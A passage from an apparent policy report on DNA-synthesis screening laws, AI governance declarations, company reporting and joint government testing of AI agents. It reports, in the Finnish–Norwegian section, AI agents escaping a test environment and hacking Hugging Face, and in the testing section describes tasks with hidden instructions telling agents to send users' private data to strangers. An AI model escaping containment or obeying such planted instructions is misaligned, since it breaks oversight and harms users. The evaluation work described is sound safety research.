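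The signatories argued that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. The law was also easy for AI companies to support, because it would cost them little and would not give one of them an advantage over another. It might even reduce the pressure on them to block biological questions, blocking that ChinaTalk says can send legitimate users to weaker models. DNA suppliers are asking for the law too, even though they would bear most of the cost.

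### What the rules require

The table compares the main rules and proposals. A nucleotide is one letter of a DNA or RNA sequence.

| Rule | Who must screen | What they check | Penalty | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium protocol | Member companies, by choice | Sequences and customers | None in law | In use |
| US framework, 2024 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, and customers whose orders raise concern | Research funding depended on compliance | Replaced |
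| US policy, November 2026 | Certified suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Sequences of at least 50 nucleotides, and customers | Loss of funding, exclusion for up to five years, liability for fraud | Takes full effect in October 2027 |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill, 2026 | Anyone selling synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the US | Sequences on an official list, and customers' identity and legitimacy | Up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations | Before the Senate |
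| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody, but the government recommends it to suppliers | Sequences and customers | None | In use; ministers considering a law |
| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Orders, including suspicious transactions; benchtop machines need built-in screening | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers, under a regulator's oversight | Sequences, customers and benchtop machines, with details left to regulations | Offences for non-compliance | Stalled |
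| ISO 20688-2, 2024 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | Orders for gene fragments, genes and genomes | None | Published |

#### The United States

The Biden administration's 2024 framework required institutions with federal research grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. In May he told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

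Companies were unsure in the interval which rules applied. ChinaTalk describes the old framework as scrapped, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned on 2 October that the framework's stricter second stage was due in eleven days and that the promised guidance had not appeared. That stage would have required suppliers to screen for dangerous functions as well as sequences from listed organisms.

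The new policy relies less on companies' own assurances. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, will check the screening software and test suppliers without warning. New benchtop DNA synthesisers must not run any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to monitor their own purchases.

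But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, which perform an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. It also leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. NIST has received no matching budget, and Drew Endy of Stanford told Science that the agency had a lot to do in a short time. A future president could change the policy without approval from Congress.

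The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January, would close most of these gaps. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules for every supplier, American or foreign, with customers in the United States. It would also have to audit suppliers, test them at random, and set up a system for them to compare worrying orders while protecting customers' privacy.

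The bill does not explicitly require suppliers to keep records, although the June letter asked for this. It also applies only to sales to people in the United States, so an American company could still ship unscreened DNA to a buyer abroad unless export controls stopped it. NTI wants Congress to cover foreign customers too, and to combine the bill with a similar House bill early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

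#### Europe, Britain and New Zealand

The EU's proposal of December 2025 has the widest scope and potentially the largest fines. A supplier with worldwide revenue of €100 million could be fined up to €5 million, several times the maximum in the American bill. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, so enforcement could vary between member states, as it does with export licences.

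Britain's guidance covers much the same checks but carries no penalty. In August 2026, The Straits Times reported, citing people familiar with the government's plans, that ministers were considering new legislation. One option was to amend existing law to require suppliers to verify that their customers were legitimate and to report warning signs. New Zealand's bill has stalled because it also deals with genetically modified organisms, a much more controversial subject than screening.

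### Standards and market access

Governments could align these rules by negotiating a common standard. The ISO standard is the first that experts have negotiated internationally for screening DNA orders. Suppliers in any country can follow it, even if their government has no policy. IBBIS serves a similar purpose with its screening tool, which it hosts in Switzerland to avoid appearing to favour one country's system.

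Voluntary standards suit countries where nobody has organised screening, even though nobody objects to it. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries had clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues recommend that such suppliers start with basic checks and improve over time, since a standard designed for the most advanced companies could put them off altogether. But a supplier that profits from not screening orders can ignore a voluntary standard.

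Mehta and Hopkins prefer to use the size of the American market, which would not require a treaty. The United States buys about 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers would have to meet American requirements to sell there. They estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

The estimate assumes that suppliers who screen for American customers will also screen for others. Many probably would, because running two systems is inconvenient, but NTI notes that the November policy does not require suppliers to check their private customers. The policy also directly covers only purchases by federally funded laboratories. If these were half of American purchases, they would make up only 15–20% of the world total. A law like the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would cover the whole American market, which is 30–40% of the world total,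 and the EU's law would add another large market.

The two routes work better together. If American and European regulators both accepted certification under the ISO standard, a supplier in South Korea could pass one audit and sell in both markets. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that trade agreements could provide for this. A shared standard would also make it harder for governments to compete for suppliers by offering weaker rules.

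#### Chinese suppliers

China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, and no national law that requires them to screen orders. If that share applies to the 700 suppliers on the IBBIS map, about 240 are Chinese. Their share of the DNA produced may differ, but the number of companies matters more to a buyer looking for one that does not screen.

Some of the largest Chinese suppliers, including BGI, GenScript and Tsingke, already screen orders and take part in the industry consortium. Mehta and Hopkins see this as evidence that common requirements can work despite mistrust between the two governments. But these companies have foreign customers and reputations to protect. A small supplier that sells only within China, or to countries without screening rules, has much less reason to care about access to the American market. Only a Chinese law would reliably cover such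 suppliers, which is why ChinaTalk wants screening on the agenda for US–China talks.

American policy could also weaken Chinese exporters' incentive to screen orders. Under the BIOSECURE Act, the US government is due to publish its first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The list will support restrictions on government purchasing, and other proposals would limit American investment in Chinese biotechnology. There may be good security reasons to exclude a particular company, but a Chinese supplier gains nothing commercially from meeting American screening rules if it expects to lose its American customers anyway.

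## Non-binding declarations on AI and what their signatories promised

Governments have mostly tried to coordinate oversight of AI models through non-binding declarations. They issued four in less than eleven weeks in autumn 2026. The United States led one on light regulation and another on protecting supply chains. Finland and Norway led a third, and France led the fourth, both on oversight of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time).

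### Why governments choose soft law

Governments agree on declarations much faster than on treaties. Years of talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention produced no agreement, but the Paris call on AI safety took less than five months. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the call grew out of talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June 2026, and six governments signed it on 9 November.

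A declaration needs no ratification. An American president can endorse one alone, but needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty. Governments can also use a declaration to back a shared aim without agreeing how to reach it, which is how the United States, China and Russia all came to support the same G20 principles in September. Companies can sign declarations too, whereas normally only states and international organisations join treaties.

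The advantages of non-binding declarations also make them easy to abandon. The United States endorsed declarations at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits under President Biden. Three weeks after President Trump took office, it refused to sign the next summit's statement.

### Three tests for a declaration

A declaration is more likely to matter if its promises are specific, if outsiders can check them, and if signatories then behave differently. Changes in behaviour are the hardest to judge, because governments often promise what they already planned to do.

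Agreements can pass all three tests without being legally binding. The Australia Group's lists pass because they set numerical limits, anyone can look up whether a member has copied them into its national list, and once it has, exporters must apply for licences. A promise to make AI "trustworthy", by contrast, contains nothing specific that an official could write into a regulation. The weakness of many AI declarations therefore comes more from their wording than from their legal status.

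### Declarations from 2019 to 2025

#### The OECD principles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI in May 2019, and the G20 drew on them for its own principles a month later. Canada and France cited both sets in a joint declaration, published by the Government of Canada, which favours AI that is transparent, explainable, robust, safe and secure, aims that few governments would openly reject.

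EU legislators closely followed the OECD's definition of an AI system when they wrote the AI Act. Countries that regulate AI differently can at least use similar words for what they are regulating.

#### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* lists 28 countries that agreed to the summit's declaration, including the United States and China. Computer Weekly reported that they were especially concerned about risks in cyber security and biotechnology. But the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by countries attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) only "encourage[s]" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The main achievement was that the United States and China signed the same description of the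 danger.

At Seoul in May 2024, a smaller group supported creating or expanding AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. The group also promised to encourage cooperation between the institutes, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). South Korea, Canada and France opened institutes within nine months. Canada had announced its plan in April, before the summit, so the declaration can't have prompted it.

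Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at Seoul, that each would publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the summit, which suggests that the deadline influenced them. Some signatories missed the deadline, but outsiders could see which ones.

#### Military AI

In February 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 governments have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Signatories say they will keep military AI within international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

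The first version also included a statement that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials removed it from the revised version they presented in November 2023, which had many more endorsements. Dropping one of the most specific commitments may have helped attract signatures. Armed forces keep most of their systems secret, so outsiders would struggle to check the remaining promises.

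#### The Paris summit of 2025

About 60 countries signed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes China, India, Japan and most of the EU. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

Their stated reasons were almost opposites. Vice President Vance had complained about excessive regulation, while the British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, found the British reason more sensible. The 799-word declaration dealt more with economic opportunity than with safety, and Olson thought it would do almost nothing to make AI safer.

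Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety, wanted governments to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. Such requirements would have met the first two criteria but would probably have drawn far fewer than 60 signatures.

### The four declarations of autumn 2026

The table compares the four texts of 2026 and a fifth that Britain has proposed. None of the four is legally binding.

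| Text | Signatories | Notable absentees | Main promises or demands | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles, 2 September | G20 ministers, including those of China and Russia | None, according to the US government | Rely on existing rules first; limit new ones to gaps | G20 leaders due to consider them in December |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission's president | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | Mandatory testing before release; shared incident reports; possibly a new international institution | No timetable |
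| Paris call for AI safety and security, 9 November | Six countries, ten companies and several civil-society groups | United States, China, Britain, Japan, Germany, European Commission; Google and Meta | Common evaluation framework; public store of results; early warnings; ways to shut models down | No timetable or penalties |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Ten members of Pax Silica | Every EU country, the European Commission, Canada, China | Protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure together | Left to each government |
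| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | None yet | Not applicable | Human oversight; disclosure of risks and incidents; independent checks | Britain to seek agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency |

#### The Carolina Principles

G20 ministers meeting at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which cover AI. They asked governments to apply each sector's existing rules where they can, and to reserve new rules for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They also asked governments to consider what people lose when a useful technology arrives late.

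Business Standard reported that the principles discourage new regulatory bodies, but the text does not mention such bodies. Governments could cite the same principles to argue for an AI regulator, on the grounds that it would fill a gap, or for having no AI law at all.

The commitments are in three lists, each headed "we aim to", and ministers agreed that countries should apply them flexibly. In a separate statement, the G20 (2026) ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing these technologies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that getting everyone to agree had taken an enormous amount of work, but it is hard to identify anything China, Russia or the EU would have to do differently. The principles therefore fail the first two tests, and the third would be difficult to apply.

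They do give the American position some diplomatic weight, because governments that oppose a new AI treaty or agency can now point to a text that every participant accepted. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner who had objected to the American chip limits, was more cautious, saying that the EU was eager for innovation but that recent attacks by rogue AI models called for close coordination.

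#### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Those attacks prompted the second text. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their call during the UN General Assembly in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, two of them Finnish, so press reports of 22 countries are slightly too high.

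The leaders called on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They called on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when models exceed certain levels of capability.

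The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass such laws. They also did not create an agency or say which capabilities would trigger a meeting, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Observers can still check whether the 20 governments introduce the testing rules they asked for. Most of them have no frontier developer to regulate, so their main leverage would be access to their markets.

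Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea merely because it involved the UN. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, Støre hoped that the G7 and the British G20 presidency would take it up, as he considered them more focused than the UN. A smaller forum might agree faster, but the G7 excludes China, and the G20 had just endorsed a text that emphasised national sovereignty.

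#### The Paris call

The French text is the most detailed on models. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating advanced systems, building on the existing network of national testing institutes. They would pay particular attention to loss of control and to misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ABC Color reports that they also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public place.

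Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and to build in a way to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. They also plan confidential channels through which employees can report dangers without fear of retaliation.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) aims for advanced AI that is safe, useful and widely available. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. Ten companies also signed, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. BetaKit reports that Google and Meta did not sign.

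Several governments, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, took part in the video meeting without signing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined for the United States. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). No EU representative was listed as a participant, and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* asked whether France was going around the EU. The Commission's absence probably does not mean it disagreed with the aims, because its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the Finnish–Norwegian call seven weeks earlier.

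The public store of test results is the easiest promise to check. Within a year or so, outsiders will be able to see whether it exists, which companies have contributed, and whether the results are detailed enough to compare models. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the announcement set no deadline, and a company could hide a bad result by calling it sensitive.

### From Pax Silica to the San Francisco Declaration

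The United States and six other governments launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. It covers the chips, minerals, energy and data centres behind AI models. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies" (reliance on suppliers that could exploit it to apply pressure), not to isolate any one country.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, also names the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the governments that announced the initiative. The Emirates formally joined early in 2026, The National reports, and Qatar and India have joined too. The Gulf states are useful to a supply-chain coalition for reasons that have little to do with how they are governed. They contribute money and energy, and the Emirates is the site of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus.

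Ten more members signed at a second summit on 25 June 2026, and the total had reached 25 by August.

In November, Pax Silica's members moved from general aims to agreeing on what they should protect. The San Francisco Declaration covers sensitive technologies, including materials and knowledge as well as finished goods, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications. Signatories said they would work together to stop theft and smuggling, and supported coordinated action against economic coercion.

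VOA (2026) lists the ten signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission did not sign, nor did any EU government, including those of Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. At least 15 of Pax Silica's 25 members therefore did not sign.

The dispute over the MATCH Act gave the Dutch government a reason to be wary of a text that covers chipmaking machines, but it does not explain why the rest of the EU did not sign. The declaration was signed by neither the Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, nor Germany, where some of ASML's most important suppliers are based.

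Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, argued that defining these foundations together lets members protect them together. A shared definition is a sensible first step, and it is more specific than anything in the Carolina Principles. But it includes any material or knowledge whose theft would help an adversary, so each government still decides what qualifies. The definition would pass the tests more clearly if members turned it into a list with thresholds, as Wassenaar's members do, and wrote that list into their own laws.

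### Which governments signed both kinds

On a first reading, the texts show the United States leading on supply chains and light regulation, and Europeans and other middle powers leading on oversight of models. The table groups the governments that best show how far this division holds.

| Government | Carolina Principles | San Francisco Declaration | Finnish–Norwegian call | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
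| United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Germany, Turkey, European Union | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Not G20 members | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland, Norway, Netherlands, Bahrain | Not G20 members | No | Yes | Yes |

Seven countries and the EU endorsed at least one text of each kind. South Africa might be an eighth. It belongs to the G20 and signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, but Trump said in late 2025 that it would not be invited to the 2026 G20.

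The Carolina Principles are weak evidence about the split, because all the G20 ministers at the meeting accepted them. The San Francisco Declaration is better evidence, and its signatures show that the split is real but incomplete. Seven of its ten signatories signed neither of the oversight texts, the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris call. The other three, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates, signed the Finnish–Norwegian call but not the Paris call.

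The two subjects are compatible, so some governments could sign both. A country can guard chip designs against theft and still want outsiders to test models for dangerous behaviour. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, defended the Finnish–Norwegian call by arguing that AI's risks cross borders and that safeguards need international cooperation. That is also a fair argument for joining a supply-chain agreement. The two could conflict later if an international testing body asked for model details that the US government wanted to keep secret.

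#### Who would bear the costs

Governments seem more willing to lead when others would bear most of the burden. An international body that inspected frontier models would mostly inspect American companies, and Finland and Norway have no developers of comparable size. Supply-chain restrictions would heavily affect the Netherlands, which signed both oversight texts but not the San Francisco Declaration.

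Canada and France fit this explanation less well, because Cohere is based in Canada and Mistral in France, and both companies signed the Paris call. But both are smaller than their American rivals, and trusted independent tests might help them win customers.

Companies also signed or supported texts of both kinds. OpenAI's Sam Altman attended the Chapel Hill meeting and backed the American call for a hands-off approach, then signed the Paris call two months later. He may see voluntary promises as a way to head off stricter laws, or he may want light regulation for most uses of AI and closer checks on the most powerful models.

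The American government is willing to control models itself. Its June order against Anthropic was more drastic than anything in the Paris call, and Bessent has been discussing with China how the two governments could warn each other about AI incidents. The administration appears to object mainly to other governments or international bodies having a say over American companies.

European governments have also become less keen on regulation. The Atlantic Council sees growing agreement between the United States and its partners that AI should serve economic growth, and cites the EU's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act. It also warns that partners fear an American "kill switch" and want more control over the systems they depend on. The June order made that fear much more concrete and probably helped persuade some governments that they should not leave oversight to Washington.

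Ifri (2025), a French think tank that later signed the Paris call, says international AI governance reflects rivalry between players whose interests often diverge. The costs described above fit that view, but it is less useful for explaining why the same government signs one oversight text and not another. France signed its own text but not the very similar Finnish–Norwegian one, which may have more to do with diplomatic prestige than with any disagreement over AI.

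Like Pax Silica, the oversight texts are not limited to democracies. Bahrain, a monarchy, signed both, and Kazakhstan signed the Finnish–Norwegian call. The six governments that signed the most detailed promises about testing therefore include Bahrain, but neither of the two countries that build the strongest models.

### The Manchester Compact and the G20 summit

Britain is trying to bring the two sides together. It signed the San Francisco Declaration and attended the Paris meeting, but did not sign the call. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact, to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026).

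Britain has some advantages as a broker. Its AI Security Institute has tested leading models, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise at the Paris meeting. Britain's signature on the San Francisco text may reassure American officials that the Compact is not a European attempt to regulate their companies. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the governments missing from the Finnish–Norwegian and Paris texts.

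But the G20 works by consensus, so any member could insist on weaker wording. In 2025 Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement because the statement lacked practical clarity. To meet the same standard, the Compact would need details such as which incidents count as serious, how many hours a company has to report one, and who receives the report. A general promise to keep humans in control would be easier to agree, but no more useful than the statement Britain rejected.

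Waiting for the Compact could also delay domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. One argument for this order is that companies would prefer similar rules in every country. But if G20 members cannot agree, Britain could end up with neither an international text nor a law. It could instead legislate first and offer its rules as a model, much as the United States took its proposed control on peptide synthesizers to the Australia Group.

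As of 5 December 2026, the G20's leaders had not decided on the Carolina Principles, which they were due to consider at their summit near Miami on 14–15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had already cut back the summit's agenda. The leaders seem likely to adopt the principles, because ministers have already agreed the text and it commits their governments to little.

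It would not rule out the British plan. The principles allow new regulation for problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and an AI agent that escapes its test environment and hacks another company is arguably such a problem.

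## Company reporting, joint model testing and binding law

Some agreements on AI require work after they are signed. Organisations have published 60 reports under a G7 code of conduct, and ten public institutes have set up a network that tests models jointly, but neither scheme imposes penalties. A Council of Europe treaty will bind governments once enough of them ratify it. The EU's AI Act already carries fines, and the European Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate two American developers under it.

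| Instrument | Who has to act | Who checks | Penalty | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations that volunteer | Nobody | None | 60 reports published |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten members, by choice | Members compare results | None | Three joint exercises published |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments that ratify | A conference of the parties | None beyond diplomatic pressure | Not yet in force |
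| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Developers that offer them in the EU | European Commission | Fines and limits on market access | Enforceable since August |

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its May 2023 summit, and its ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct that December. The code lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a questionnaire on how organisations apply the code. The original version had 39 questions, on subjects from risk assessment and information security to research spending (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*).

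By late November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from the first round and 35 from 2026. About 16 organisations reported both times, so the 60 reports come from roughly 44 organisations. These include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. No Chinese company is on the list.

In May, the OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire, which more than 50 organisations pledged to complete. Amazon and Mistral were among them, but neither had a 2026 report on the list six months later.

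The OECD (2025) analysed 20 early reports and found that larger technology firms generally had more advanced practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole. Few other organisations used watermarks or similar tools to mark AI-generated content.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, ranging from 9 to 60 pages, and were more critical. Most reports did not clearly separate measures already in place from plans, and few gave figures such as error rates. Some leading model developers mainly referred readers to documents they had already published. Thirteen reports described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models.

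The problem was partly that many questions asked only whether an organisation did something. A company could truthfully say that it tests its models for misuse without revealing which models it tested or how often they failed. A government worried about stolen model weights would likewise learn little from the answers on information security.

The OECD publishes the answers without reviewing or verifying them, and warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The revised questionnaire should make reports easier to compare, since it separates companies that build models from those that build applications or use them, but it does not add any verification. Bogen and colleagues want organisations to state which parts of a report have been independently audited, and suggest that governments could take good reports into account when they buy AI.

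Answering the questions can still help a company find gaps and settle who is responsible for what. Customers can also see which suppliers have answered. But a dishonest company could file an impressive report, and outsiders would often have no way to tell that it was false.

### A network of government testers

Public institutes that test models could check some of what companies report. On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco.

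A year later, members dropped "safety" from the group's name and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already renamed their own institutes the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network's narrower aim of improving the science of testing may also have been easier to accept for an American administration hostile to international regulation.

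The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no later published exercise (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

### What happened when nine members tested agents

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members tested agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for hacking. The testers did not name the models, because they mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests.

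#### Fraud and leaks

Singapore's testers gave 156 tasks in each of nine languages to two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A model passed a task if it refused a malicious request or handled a harmless one safely.

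The larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, some pass rates reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop is only a rough sign that safeguards work less well when a model can take actions.

Differences between languages are harder to interpret. The larger model passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that gap is about:

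1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 156 + 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.11

That is 11 percentage points, slightly more than the gap. Comparing the languages task by task could narrow the margin, because the tasks were translations of each other.

Two other models marked the agents' work, and people then marked it independently. The marking models disagreed with the people on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People also disagreed with each other about what counted as unsafe, for example whether an agent may send a doctor a patient's data without removing the patient's name.

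#### Hacking

British, Australian and EU testers ran two openly released models on two sets of hacking puzzles, one with 40 professional-level tasks and the other with 79 easier ones. The models got ten attempts at each task while the testers changed one setting at a time.

The choice of puzzles mattered far more than any setting. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely helped. Making the models' output more random reduced one model's success rate but not the other's, although the report's detailed results and summary differ on which model was affected.

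Some failures were the testers' fault. One task told the models to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. Technical faults appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

Suppose that governments agreed to restrict any model that solved at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model scores 45%, and 13% of its failures involve a technical fault. If it would have solved all of those tasks on a working system, its true score is:

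45% + (55% × 13%) ≈ 52%

Two institutes testing the same model in good faith could disagree on whether it exceeds the limit. Chip controls avoid most of this problem because officials can calculate a chip's performance density from its specifications. To limit what a model can do, governments would have to agree on the test tasks, settings, scoring and computer system, as well as the limit itself.

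The network has begun that work. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first guide to good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide, which covers how to choose tasks, keep settings and scoring comparable, get a model's best performance and record the results. Members plan to work on agents next.

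#### Members that cannot run the tests

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. France, South Korea, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran some tests of their own in the third exercise. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them. The published records do not show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, nor do they show whether either wanted to.

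If a common control is based on test results, a government that cannot repeat a test has to trust the government that ran it, or the company. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead part of an exercise. That would cost more, but it would give members a better chance of catching each other's mistakes.

### Joint tests for hacking, separate tests for biology

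Network members have jointly tested AI models' hacking skills, but none of the three published exercises covered biological weapons. The American and British institutes do most of the known government testing in that field, usually each working separately with a company.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI has evaluated the company's models for cyber, chemical and biological risks. The UK's AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave the British testers versions of models with some protections removed, and they sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

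The two institutes also run joint tests. In July 2026 they assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on 16 July and planned to publish as an open-weight model by 27 July (CAISI, 2026). They found it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it achieved no full exploits, while leading American models managed 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The assessment could warn defenders before the weights came out, but neither government could stop the release.

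Biological tests are riskier to share. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on chemical and biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues warned that export controls may also cover some of the records. But withholding material leaves other governments with conclusions they cannot reproduce.

Britain's AI institute is bigger than its American counterpart, CAISI, but the United States has the AI companies. Britain has committed £360 million to its institute, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express). The British figure covers more than one year, so the true gap is smaller than it looks. In May, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing before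 release and in classified settings (Edwards 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

The Office of the National Cyber Director made the White House's September request to withhold new models from British testers, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The British institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements, so a company can withdraw it without breaking any law.

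### The Council of Europe convention

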